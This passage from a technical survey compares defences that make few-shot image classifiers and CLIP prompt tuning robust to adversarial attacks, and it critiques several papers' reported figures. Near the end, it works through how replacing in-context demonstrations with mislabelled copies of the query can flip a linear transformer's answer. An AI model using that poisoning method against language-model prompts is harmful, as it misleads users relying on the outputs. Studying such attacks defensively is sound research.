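Subramanya and Pirsiavash reached the opposite conclusion with a better version of robust transfer. Their version, which keeps a running average of the extractor's weights and uses their calibrated-centroid head, reached 33.41% robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet, compared with 32.18% for adversarial querying. Both methods used ResNet18 extractors.

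The head computes a reference point for each support image from its feature vector $z_j$:

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z_j+\sum_{i\in N_j}\mu_i^{b}\Big)$$

$N_j$ is the set of $m$ base classes whose average feature vectors $\mu_i^b$ are closest to $z_j$. After averaging these points for each class, the head scales the centroids and the query to the same length and picks the centroid whose direction is closest to the query's. Before any of these steps, it takes the square root of every feature to make the distribution closer to a Gaussian. Subramanya and Pirsiavash got the best results with $m = 2$, so the photograph contributes one third of the centroid and the two base classes the rest.

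In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true class centres were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), but the single support photographs were at (2, −1.5) and (−2, 1.5), so a query at (1.5, 1.5) was only 0.3 units from the boundary. Suppose the two base classes nearest to the first photograph have averages at (2.4, 0.6) and (1.6, 0.3), and the two nearest to the second have averages at (−2.4, −0.6) and (−1.6, −0.3). Averaging each photograph with its two base-class averages moves the prototypes to (2, −0.2) and (−2, 0.2). The query is now 1.34 units from the boundary, close to the 1.5 it would have with perfect prototypes.

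The base classes don't always help this much. The head chooses those closest to the photograph, so if the photograph is atypical, their averages may be off in the same direction. If those averages were at (2.4, −1.2) and (1.6, −1.2) instead, the distance would rise only to 0.44.

The next table gives robust accuracy in 5-shot tasks for Subramanya and Pirsiavash's version of adversarial querying and for robust transfer with two heads. The WideResNets and DenseNet161 are larger networks than ResNet18, and tieredImageNet is a larger dataset, with 351 base classes.

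| Images and network | Adversarial querying | Transfer, linear head | Transfer, calibrated centroids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniImageNet, ResNet18 | 32.18% | 30.63% | 33.41% |
| miniImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 33.62% | 32.29% | 35.40% |
| miniImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 33.62% | 30.52% | 36.06% |
| miniImageNet, DenseNet161 | 16.69% | 27.11% | 33.87% |
| CIFAR-FS, ResNet18 | 34.24% | 31.60% | 39.13% |
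| CUB, ResNet18 | 37.10% | 37.06% | 44.33% |
| tieredImageNet, ResNet18 | 43.73% | 40.30% | 44.64% |

Robust transfer does worse than adversarial querying in most rows when it uses an ordinary linear head, as Goldblum and colleagues found, but better in every row when it uses calibrated centroids. The 1-shot results are similar but with smaller gaps, and adversarial querying does better in one of them (23.81% against 22.91% on WideResNet-28-10).

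### Why the two groups disagree

On 5-shot miniImageNet with ResNet18, robust transfer overtook adversarial querying only when it combined calibrated centroids with weight averaging. It reached 30.42% with calibrated centroids alone and 30.63% with weight averaging alone, compared with 32.18% for adversarial querying.

Both improvements could also be applied to a meta-trained extractor. Its training can keep a running average of the weights, and anyone with the base-class images can compute the class averages that the centroid head needs. Adversarial querying used neither in this comparison. The result shows that a good head and weight averaging can make up for simpler training, but it doesn't show that simpler training gives a better extractor.

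Subramanya and Pirsiavash's version of adversarial querying may also have been weaker than the original. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, they measured 34.24% accuracy under attack for their version with a ResNet18. Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.80% with a smaller network and R2-D2's ridge-regression head, under an attack with the same budget, step size and number of steps. The 44.80% is also higher than the 39.13% for the calibrated centroids.

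Network size is a weaker explanation. Adversarial querying did badly on the two DenseNets that Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested, and they describe scaling up meta-learning with PGD as difficult. Goldblum and colleagues' small networks might also have struggled to separate 64 base classes under attack. But robust transfer has worked on other small networks. In 2022, Dong and colleagues reported that, with the small Conv4-64 extractor, a transfer method reached 37.95% robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet and adversarial querying reached 28.16%.

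### Reweighting and feature purification

That 2022 method adds three parts to ordinary adversarial training on the base classes. One is an auxiliary classifier that predicts whether a feature vector came from a clean or an attacked image, and the extractor learns features that make this possible. Dong and colleagues argue that learning the difference helps the features generalise to attacked images of new classes.

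The second part gives more weight to the images that are easiest to attack. If $t$ is the number of attack steps needed to change the network's answer, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $v$ is the rise in loss, an image's weight is

$$w = \frac12\cdot\frac{1+\tanh(4-10t/T)}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest rise in the batch. Training used seven steps. An image that flips after one step gets almost the full half from the first term, one that flips after three gets 0.18, and one that takes all seven gets practically nothing. The second term separates images that need the same number of steps.

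The third part is a feature purifier, a small network placed after the extractor. It learns to turn the features of an attacked image back into those of the clean original and to leave clean features unchanged. Dong and colleagues included the purifier in the model that PGD attacked, since such a defence can seem effective merely because the attacker ignores it.

With a ResNet12 extractor and ordinary prototypes, the full method reached 50.71% robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet, compared with 30.80% for adversarial querying in the same tests. Most of that lead comes from the plain transfer baseline, which reached 47.41% without the method's new parts. The new parts helped more with one example per class, raising robust accuracy from 29.13% to 35.18%.

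The baseline of 47.41% is surprisingly high, because Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 30.42% from a similar combination, an adversarially trained extractor without weight averaging plus a centroid head. A difference in attack strength probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two groups' figures for adversarial querying are close, 32.18% and 30.80%. Overfitting may explain some of it. Long adversarial training can overfit, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 passes over the data, while Dong and colleagues trained for 100 and cut the learning rate sharply after 60 and 80. Overfitting would also explain why weight averaging helped Subramanya and Pirsiavash, but averaging added only about three points. Attacking both groups' extractors with the same code would show how much of the 17-point gap is real.

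### Joining similarity learning and class learning

In 2024, Junhao Dong and a partly different team combined meta-learning with transfer in a method called RESISTANCE. Dong and colleagues train two copies of the extractor side by side. One copy learns by comparing queries with prototypes in mock tasks, much as in adversarial querying. The other learns to recognise all the base classes at once. Both use a TRADES-type loss. The method merges their weights, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$, into a third set:

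$$\theta_u \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_u + 0.01\Big(\tfrac12\theta_s+\tfrac12\theta_c\Big)$$

The merged weights are a running average over time and across the two extractors. Late in training, the method copies these weights back into both extractors every ten updates, which stops the two from drifting apart. After training, the user keeps only the merged extractor and fits a logistic-regression head to the clean support set.

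The two copies face different classification problems, so attacks on the same image can go in different directions. RESISTANCE therefore starts both attacks from a shared perturbation for each class, which disrupts all the extractors. It also lowers the learning rate of whichever copy is currently more robust so that the other can catch up. The rate falls by a third if an attack changes one copy's outputs twice as much as the other's.

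In the following results, all with a ResNet12 extractor, each cell gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Images | Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniImageNet | Adversarial querying | 41.89%, 20.53%, 17.81% | 64.47%, 30.80%, 25.72% |
| miniImageNet | 2022 method | 45.81%, 35.18%, 32.61% | 64.60%, 50.71%, 47.59% |
| miniImageNet | RESISTANCE | 50.28%, 36.06%, 33.71% | 68.79%, 53.84%, 50.52% |
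| CIFAR-FS | Adversarial querying | 47.40%, 29.55%, 27.46% | 65.78%, 44.01%, 41.56% |
| CIFAR-FS | 2022 method | 48.13%, 39.29%, 35.76% | 66.99%, 52.66%, 50.91% |
| CIFAR-FS | RESISTANCE | 55.78%, 44.05%, 41.57% | 74.83%, 61.61%, 58.76% |

The 2022 paper had not used AutoAttack, so these results are also a harder test of the earlier method. Its accuracy fell only two to four points further than under PGD. Because one of the attacks in AutoAttack doesn't use gradients, this makes it less likely that the method seems robust only because PGD can't get useful gradients from it. At a budget of 12/255 the gap is wider, with the 2022 method's accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet at 47.39% under PGD and 40.92% under AutoAttack.

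The retest still warrants some caution because its team includes two of the method's inventors and a few entries in the 2024 tables look wrong. On one dataset, a robust version of MAML scored 18.75% under AutoAttack but 15.91% under the Carlini–Wagner attack alone. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, so it should lower the score at least about as much as a single one.

Combining the two kinds of learner seems to help more than combining two of the same kind. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.33% with two similarity learners, 51.17% with two class learners, and 58.76% with one of each. Dong and colleagues report in their supplement that the mixed pair's accuracy fell to 56.60% when the support images of the mock tasks were added to the class learner's training data. They suspect that this interferes with the prototypes that the similarity learner builds from the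 same images.

RESISTANCE also performs nearly as well when trained with faster attacks. On miniImageNet, full training took 16.9 hours. A version that attacked each training image in a single step took 5.3 hours and reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack in 5-shot tasks, compared with 50.52% for the original.

### Meta-learning or transfer?

In the 2024 paper's tests on CIFAR-FS, training on all the base classes led to smaller relative drops in accuracy than meta-learning did. These tests are a more direct comparison than the earlier studies because both learners use the same type of loss and the same network designs. The 5-shot accuracies behind those drops are as follows.

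| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Similarity (meta-learning) | 68.57% | 45.65% |
| ResNet-18 | All base classes (transfer) | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | Similarity (meta-learning) | 72.44% | 49.85% |
| ResNet-34 | All base classes (transfer) | 69.92% | 53.61% |

Training on all the base classes gives three to four points more robust accuracy than meta-learning, but about two and a half points less natural accuracy. Two groups' results for plain robust transfer differ by 17 points, so the details of training seem to matter more than the choice between meta-learning and transfer. A group can easily find either approach ahead if it tunes its own method more carefully than its baseline.

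### Moving to a different collection of images

The novel classes in these benchmarks come from the same collection as the base classes. A harder test is to train the extractor on one collection and build the few-shot classifier on another. The table gives the 2024 paper's figures for 5-shot accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | miniImageNet to CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-FS to miniImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
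| Adversarial querying | 30.97% | 14.20% |
| 2022 method | 42.03% | 30.17% |
| RESISTANCE | 50.26% | 34.96% |

RESISTANCE does worse when its feature extractor is trained on a different dataset from the one it is tested on. Training on miniImageNet and testing on CIFAR-FS lowers its accuracy by 8.5 points compared with training on CIFAR-FS itself. The loss is larger in the other direction, from the tiny images of CIFAR-FS to the larger ones of miniImageNet, at 15.6 points. With only one example per class, accuracy in that direction is 21.65%, hardly better than giving the same answer every time.

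The 2022 paper reported better cross-collection results for its own method under PGD (52.72% and 40.40% in the two directions) than the later paper did (45.17% and 33.19%). The later results are closer to what the 2022 paper found without the clean-or-attacked classifier (46.85% and 35.11%), so the later team may have tested a slightly different version. The 2022 figures are best treated as provisional.

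### A claim of resilience at 0.30

Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, claim much greater robustness. Their network represents each class by a Gaussian distribution of features instead of a single prototype, and compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2 = 1-\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The network also uses attention, which emphasises the most informative parts of an image, and trains on attacked features and on images with random noise. Lee and colleagues describe it as resilient to attacks up to $\epsilon = 0.30$. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about 76/255, nearly ten times the usual budget. They report these accuracies on 5-shot miniImageNet:

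| Budget | Trained against attacks | Not trained against attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.10 | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.20 | 70.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.30 | 66.0% | 35.6% |

The right-hand column suggests that the attack was very weak. Without a defence, the network is as accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) as on clean images, and it still classifies more than a third of queries correctly at 0.30. By contrast, undefended ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet fell to zero accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget of 8/255.

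Lee and colleagues describe the attack as the single-step fast gradient sign method. Their formula also adds the change to feature maps inside the network rather than to pixels, in which case $\epsilon$ has no fixed relation to a pixel budget. The 66.0% therefore can't be compared with the results for RESISTANCE or adversarial querying. A test with PGD or AutoAttack on pixels at 8/255 would make a comparison possible.

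After adversarial training, this network was also 1.4 points more accurate on clean 5-shot miniImageNet than its undefended predecessor, whereas the methods tested against PGD all lose natural accuracy as they gain robustness. This too would make sense if the training attacks were mild.

Other recent methods start from large pre-trained models. They include LeFCert, from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, and the method in *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026). Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of extractors trained on 64 base classes, because the pre-trained models were trained on far more images.

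### Guarantees against altered queries

All these robust accuracies were measured using attacks that may miss a harmful change. LeFCert instead proves robustness, but only against altered support images. Subramanya and Pirsiavash made a small attempt to prove robustness against altered queries, using interval bound propagation.

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. At a budget of 8/255, each pixel value becomes a range from 8/255 below its original value to 8/255 above. Each layer then calculates the lowest and highest outputs possible for its range of inputs. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final ranges show that the correct class always scores highest, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The ranges tend to be too wide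 because each step assumes that all its inputs can take their worst values together, so the method can fail to prove that a safe query is safe. Training with these ranges makes them narrower.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained a ResNet18 this way on the CIFAR-FS base classes for 1,000 passes, then fitted classifier heads to clean 1-shot support sets.

| Head | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
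| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 37.01% | 26.77% | 21.79% |
| Calibrated centroids | 37.72% | 28.12% | 23.25% |

With calibrated centroids, the true robust accuracy on these tasks must lie between 23.25% and 28.12%. The guaranteed minimum is barely better than the 20% from always giving the same answer. The same head on an extractor trained with PGD had 48.89% natural accuracy and 27.16% under attack, so verified training had 11 points lower natural accuracy for about the same measured robustness.

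### What the best methods leave unsolved

Even the best method tested against AutoAttack is much less accurate on clean queries than an undefended classifier. The next table compares RESISTANCE with the clean accuracies Lee and colleagues report for undefended MetaOptNet, which also used a ResNet12 extractor. FC100 is another benchmark made from CIFAR-100, split so that the novel classes have less in common with the base classes.

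| Task | Undefended, natural | RESISTANCE, natural | RESISTANCE, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 62.6% | 50.28% | 33.71% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 78.6% | 68.79% | 50.52% |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 72.6% | 55.78% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 84.3% | 74.83% | 58.76% |
| FC100, 1-shot | 41.1% | 37.75% | 23.18% |
| FC100, 5-shot | 55.5% | 51.69% | 34.66% |

On miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the defence lowers natural accuracy by about 10 points with five examples per class and by 12 to 17 points with one. The drop is smaller on FC100, where the undefended classifier was less accurate to begin with. Newer undefended classifiers are more accurate than MetaOptNet, so a user who chose robustness today would lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

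With one photograph per class, classifiers still misclassify most attacked queries. RESISTANCE gets about one in three right on miniImageNet, which is 14 points better than always choosing the same class, but on FC100 it is only three points better. Adding four photographs per class raises RESISTANCE's accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 to 17 points. Switching from the 2022 method to RESISTANCE with the same number of photographs raises accuracy under AutoAttack by one to eight points.

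## Does large-scale pre-training remove the weakness?

Most of the extractors discussed so far learned from tens of thousands of photographs. Many newer few-shot classifiers start from models trained on hundreds of millions of images, so their features should separate new classes well from very few examples. Those features could still be easy to attack, and CLIP allows an unusually direct test of this.

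CLIP learned from about 400 million images and their captions. Its image encoder turns a picture $x$ into a feature vector $z(x)$, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector in the same space. To build a classifier, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a kestrel". If $t_k$ is the vector for the phrase of class $k$, then

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z(x),t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(z(x),t_j)/\tau)}$$

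Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ determines how strongly the probabilities favour the closest phrase. The classifier uses the phrase vectors as ProtoNet uses its prototypes, but they require no labelled photographs. The classifier has no support set, so its fragility can't come from having a small one.

CLIP is very fragile despite its large-scale pre-training. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* reports results for ordinary CLIP on 11 datasets, including everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, textures and satellite images. Accuracy averaged 61.91% on unaltered pictures and 4.26% under 100-step PGD at a budget of only 1/255, a relative drop of 93%. Some boundaries may be badly placed because the phrase describing a class may be an imperfect prototype, but training on 400 million images clearly didn't make the features robust.

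### Tuning a prompt against attacks

Adversarially retraining every weight of such a model is expensive. Prompt tuning is a cheaper alternative that leaves both encoders fixed. It replaces the vectors that represent the words "a photo of a" with vectors $v$ that training can adjust freely. Adversarial prompt tuning chooses them to classify attacked photographs correctly:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(x+\delta,\,t(v),\,y\big)\Big]$$

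All classes share the same adjustable vectors, so with 16 photographs for each of 100 classes, one prompt is trained on 1,600 photographs, compared with 25 in a 5-way 5-shot support set.

A text prompt can move only the class vectors, which act as the head. An attack still shifts the image features as far as before. Adding adjustable vectors to the image encoder's input can change the features too. FAP, the method that *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* introduced in 2024, does both. It adds two vectors at each of the image encoder's first nine layers and uses a linear map to compute matching vectors for the text encoder. Training adjusts about 0.4 million numbers in total, using the loss

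$$L_{\text{CE}}(x)+\lambda\,\big(1+\cos(z,\tilde z)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attacked copy of $x$, and $z$ and $\tilde z$ are their image features. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and KL measures how much the predictions for the two copies differ.

The cosine factor is unusual because it rewards the model for making the features of clean and attacked images different. Without it, the attacks used in training tended to produce features almost identical to the clean ones, and the model learned little from them. A large feature shift is harmless if it runs parallel to the decision boundaries, and the KL term encourages this by keeping the model's predictions for the two images similar. In one comparison, adding the cosine factor raised robust accuracy from 37.70% to 39.15%.

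The next table gives results averaged over the 11 datasets, with a budget of 1/255. All of them start from ordinary CLIP. Each pair gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Photographs per class | Image prompt with fixed text | Text prompt only | FAP | Relative drop for FAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32.81%, 14.04% | 52.02%, 3.75% | 35.42%, 7.88% | 78% |
| 2 | 32.87%, 13.20% | 52.85%, 4.33% | 48.17%, 14.05% | 71% |
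| 4 | 34.13%, 13.08% | 56.42%, 4.55% | 53.38%, 19.59% | 63% |
| 8 | 34.00%, 13.77% | 58.68%, 5.71% | 62.17%, 29.51% | 53% |
| 16 | 33.59%, 14.28% | 60.73%, 6.42% | 65.32%, 34.61% | 47% |

FAP's robust accuracy more than quadruples between one and 16 photographs per class, and its relative drop shrinks by about 31 percentage points. For other methods using a frozen extractor, going from one example to five usually changed the relative drop by less than ten points. Those methods used the examples only to place the class boundaries, while FAP also uses its photographs to train the defence.

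Tuning CLIP on one photograph per class is not enough to make it robust. It raises robust accuracy from 4.26% to 7.88% but lowers natural accuracy from 61.91% to 35.42%. On satellite images, FAP classified none of the attacked ones correctly with one photograph per class and 39.73% with 16.

Adversarial prompt tuning can also fail because of the particular photographs used for training. On the texture dataset with eight photographs per class, some runs that trained only on attacked images stopped improving almost immediately, while others with the same settings succeeded. Tuning on clean images before attacked ones fixed a failed run, as did including the clean images in the loss, which FAP does.

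### Why the fixed text prompt stays flat

With fixed text, robust accuracy stayed between 13% and 14.3% however many photographs were available. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* attributes this to the handwritten phrases, which describe what a picture shows but don't help with the changes an attacker makes. When only the text was learned, robust accuracy stayed under 7%. It rose well above 14% only when training adjusted the prompts of both encoders.

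The flat average also hides some outright training failures. With 16 training images per class, the fixed-text method classified only about 1% of unaltered images correctly on the food and action datasets, no better than guessing among each dataset's 101 classes.

Keeping the text fixed can work with far more training data. Tuning a larger image prompt on all of ImageNet gave an average robust accuracy of 25.21% on other datasets, compared with 12.97% for a smaller prompt tuned on 16 photographs per class. FAP reached 25.06% with the same 16 photographs per class, or 1.25% of ImageNet. Training FAP took 0.71 days on one graphics card, while tuning on the full dataset took 49.9 days.

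### Training on a population of attacks

FAP trains against one altered copy of each photograph. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, argue that this covers too little of the space around the photograph, and that a single search can miss the most harmful changes. Their method, ER-APT, evolves a population of nine altered copies:

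1. Each copy takes a gradient step that increases the loss, as in PGD.
2. The algorithm keeps the three copies with the highest loss.
3. It makes three more by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the budget.
4. It makes another three by blending randomly chosen pairs of the copies it kept.

These nine copies start the next round. After the last round, the three most harmful copies train the prompt.

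ER-APT also adjusts the balance between clean and attacked images during training. It divides each loss by its value in the previous pass and gives more weight to the loss that is falling more slowly. If the clean loss falls to 80% of its previous value and the robust loss (the loss on attacked images) falls to 95%, the weight on the clean loss drops from 1.0 to about 0.93 and the weight on the robust loss rises from 1.5 to about 1.61.

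With 16 photographs per class, Jia and colleagues report 66.60% natural accuracy and a 1.61-point gain in robust accuracy over FAP, to about 36.2%. Training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. Doubling the photographs from eight to 16 improved FAP by about five points, much more than the better attack search added.

Their reported results under AutoAttack aren't reliable confirmation. Average robust accuracy is 37.45% for FAP and 40.74% for ER-APT, both higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger attack. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, FAP scores 24.53% under AutoAttack and 67.33% under PGD, but on the food dataset it scores 52.63% under AutoAttack and 26.67% under PGD. The figures may belong to different columns or settings.

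Jia and colleagues also offer a theorem that if the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$, and every permitted change lies within $\eta$ of some member, then no permitted change raises the loss above $\gamma$ plus a constant times $\eta$. This doesn't follow as stated, because one member can have a high loss even when the average is low. Nine copies also can't come close to every permitted change in an image with around 150,000 pixel values, so even a corrected bound would guarantee little.

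### The starting model or the few photographs?

Some researchers start from a version of CLIP that is already robust. TeCoA, for example, is CLIP adversarially retrained so that attacked images still match the right phrases. *Learning What Not to Learn* reports results for FAP tuned from TeCoA, so we can compare how much the starting model and the photographs each contribute.

In these tests, the researchers split each dataset's classes into two groups, labelled "seen" and "unseen" in the table. They tuned the prompt on 16 photographs per seen class and tested it on both groups. The budget is 1/255, and the results are averages over the same 11 datasets.

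| Starting model | Photographs for tuning | Seen classes: natural, robust | Unseen classes: natural, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 16 per seen class | 70.52%, 38.05% | 49.58%, 21.86% |
| TeCoA | None | 54.38%, 40.07% | 55.57%, 41.64% |
| TeCoA | 16 per seen class | 72.36%, 57.27% | 56.62%, 43.34% |

Ordinary CLIP without tuning has 4.26% robust accuracy over all classes. On seen classes, the 16 photographs alone add about 34 points to that, the robust starting model alone adds about 36, and the two together add 53. The figures come from two research groups with slightly different settings, but the starting model contributes at least as much as the photographs.

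On unseen classes, nearly all the robustness comes from the starting model, TeCoA, and tuning it raises robust accuracy by less than two points. Using TeCoA in place of labelled photographs has drawbacks, though. Its robustness comes from extra adversarial training on a large dataset, and without tuning it is several points less accurate than ordinary CLIP on unaltered pictures.

### When tuning harms the unseen classes

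*Learning What Not to Learn* reports that plain adversarial tuning of the text prompt, at a budget of 4/255, raises TeCoA's robust accuracy on seen classes from 14.62% to 27.40% but lowers it on unseen classes from 16.14% to 10.96%. The paper calls this "robust generalization overfitting" and attributes it to shortcuts, which are features that separate the attacked training images but have little to do with what the classes look like in general.

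Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the horizontal coordinate describes the real difference between birds and other things, and the vertical one is a shortcut. Birds from seen classes centre on (1.5, 3) and other things on (−1.5, −3). A classifier that separates these centres as widely as possible weights the vertical coordinate twice as heavily as the horizontal one. If the shortcut reverses for unseen classes, new birds centre on (1.5, −3). Their score is 1.5 × 1.5 − 3 × 3 = −6.75, which is negative, so the classifier labels them as other things even without an attack.

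The paper's August 2026 method, ADAPT, tries to draw shortcuts into separate prompts, called decoys. At each step it attacks a batch of photographs using the main prompt, then trains a randomly chosen decoy to classify them while moving its class vectors away from those of the handwritten phrases. The main prompt also learns to classify the attacked images, with two additional terms in its loss:

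$$L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde x)+\beta\,\lVert t-t_H\rVert_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_d)$$

The middle term keeps the class vectors $t$ close to those of the handwritten phrases, $t_H$. The last term pushes the average class vector of the main prompt, $\bar t$, to be perpendicular to that of the decoy, $\bar t_d$. ADAPT discards the decoys after training, so they don't slow down predictions.

ADAPT raises robust accuracy on unseen classes to 15.65%, which recovers most of the lost accuracy but is slightly below untuned TeCoA's 16.14%. Without the last term, the decoys have no effect on the main prompt, and robust accuracy is 13.16%. The decoys therefore account for about half of the recovery, and staying close to the handwritten phrases accounts for the rest. A version of ADAPT with prompts in both encoders reaches 17.76%.

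The paper also proves an upper limit on the error rate for unseen classes. The proof assumes that the handwritten phrases already classify most images correctly by a clear margin without the shortcut part of the features. The limit therefore can't be lower than the error rate of those phrases. That rate is about 84% on unseen classes under attack at 4/255, so the proof gives very little assurance in practice.

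### Scores with one, four and 16 photographs

*Learning What Not to Learn* also tests tuning on all the classes of a dataset with one, four or 16 photographs each. Its summary score, H, is the harmonic mean of natural accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$:

$$H=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

A classifier gets a high H only if its natural and robust accuracies are both reasonably high. Untuned TeCoA has 33.67% natural accuracy and 10.79% robust accuracy, which gives an H of 16.34%. The next table shows average H over the 11 datasets at a budget of 4/255. All three methods start from TeCoA.

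| Method | 1 photograph per class | 4 per class | 16 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial text prompt | 17.40% | 21.91% | 29.02% |
| FAP | 19.55% | 22.77% | 28.39% |
| ADAPT with prompts in both encoders | 19.96% | 24.78% | 30.11% |

ADAPT leads the worst of these methods by less than three points at every shot count, while going from one to 16 photographs raises its score by more than ten points. TeCoA's own score of 16.34% is about four-fifths of ADAPT's 1-shot score and a little over half of its 16-shot score.

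With one photograph per class, ADAPT has 38.06% natural and 13.53% robust accuracy, a relative drop of 64%, compared with 68% before tuning. With 16 photographs per class, robust accuracy is about 21% and the relative drop is about 59%. More photographs make this classifier less fragile, but the effect is much smaller than it was for FAP starting from ordinary CLIP. The larger budget may explain part of the difference.

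How much the photographs help depends on the dataset. Using 16 per class raised the H score from 13.78% for untuned TeCoA to 45.52% on flowers, but only from 16.19% to 18.52% on ImageNet. Adversarial training on a large general collection probably leaves more to learn about flower species than about the objects in that collection.

### Few-shot anomaly detection

Not every large pre-trained model uses text. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* builds a detector on DINOv2, a model pre-trained on images alone. A user supplies a few pictures of intact objects. DINOv2 divides each into small square patches and computes a feature vector for each one, and the detector stores these vectors in a memory bank $M$. To inspect a new picture, it measures how far each patch $p$ is from the nearest stored patch:

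$$d(p)=\min_{q\in M}\big(1-\cos(p,q)\big)$$

The picture's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so a small scratch can raise it even if everything else looks normal.

The nearest stored patch can change suddenly as the picture changes, which makes this detector's gradients unreliable. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and ran PGD through it. The attack makes intact areas look unusual and damaged areas look normal. Without a defence, a larger support set helps the detector little under attack.

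The defence has two parts. The first shifts each picture by a few pixels in several ways and takes the median of the results, since attacks depend on where the patch boundaries fall. The second is a feature purifier, like the one in Dong and colleagues' 2022 method, trained on clean, noisy and attacked copies of the support pictures. DINOv2 stays unchanged.

The number of pictures matters much more once this defence is in place. On one dataset, AUROC under attack (where guessing gives 50%) rose from 65.1% with one picture to 82.6% with eight, while AUROC on unaltered pictures barely changed. One picture is enough for the detector to describe an intact object, but not enough to train the purifier well, because all the attacked features it trains on come from that picture.

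### Learning from examples in a prompt

In in-context learning, the demonstrations in a language model's prompt serve as its support set, and the weights stay fixed. (LM-BFF, which Nookala and colleagues tested, also puts solved examples in its input, but it retrains the model too.) In a simple transformer with one linear attention layer, the score for a query $x$ can be written as

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top\Gamma x$$

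where $x_i$ are the $n$ demonstrations and $y_i$ their labels, +1 or −1. Earlier training sets the matrix $\Gamma$, which stays the same for every new task. If $\Gamma$ leaves vectors unchanged, this is the averaging learner from the Gaussian model.

Any robustness that the demonstrations don't supply has to come from $\Gamma$, which is set during pre-training. In the October 2026 proof for linear transformers, $\Gamma$ could be optimal for robust prediction only if the pre-training was adversarial, and even then robust prediction took more demonstrations than ordinary prediction.

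An attacker may instead alter the demonstrations. In the earlier worked example, which had 10,000 coordinates, an unaltered query scored 10,000 on average. Altering one demonstration within the example's perturbation budget of 0.5 per coordinate can lower the score by about $20{,}300/n$. The table compares the average scores after three kinds of attack, where a negative score means a wrong answer.

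| Demonstrations | Query altered | One demonstration altered | All demonstrations altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10,300 | −10,300 | −10,300 |
| 5 | 200 | 5,900 | −10,300 |
| 25 | 4,170 | 9,200 | −10,300 |

As with support poisoning in ProtoNet, adding demonstrations dilutes the effect of one altered example but doesn't help if the attacker alters all of them. If there is only one demonstration, altering it does as much damage as altering the query.

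This protection depends on the limit of 0.5. An attacker who knows the query and can replace a whole demonstration could swap in a copy of the query with the wrong label. That copy contributes about −260,000 to the sum, while each unaltered demonstration contributes about 10,000. On average, one copy is enough to make the answer wrong in a prompt of up to 26 demonstrations, and a copy scaled to larger values could outweigh many more.

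Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, so complete replacement may be the more realistic threat to a language model whose demonstrations come from an untrusted source. But real language models have many non-linear layers and don't simply average their demonstrations, so the calculation can't predict how many altered examples would mislead one or whether a larger model would resist better.

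### Does a larger model need fewer examples?

*Learning What Not to Learn* gives some direct evidence on scale by testing TeCoA with two image encoders, ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 also divides pictures into smaller patches. The table shows results on seen classes at 4/255, before and after tuning the text prompt with ADAPT. The averages cover ten datasets, excluding ImageNet.

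| Image encoder | Photographs per class | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 0 | 44.6% | 15.0% | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | 61.3% | 28.9% | 53% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0 | 49.3% | 35.5% | 28% |
| ViT-L/14 | 16 | 76.3% | 61.2% | 20% |

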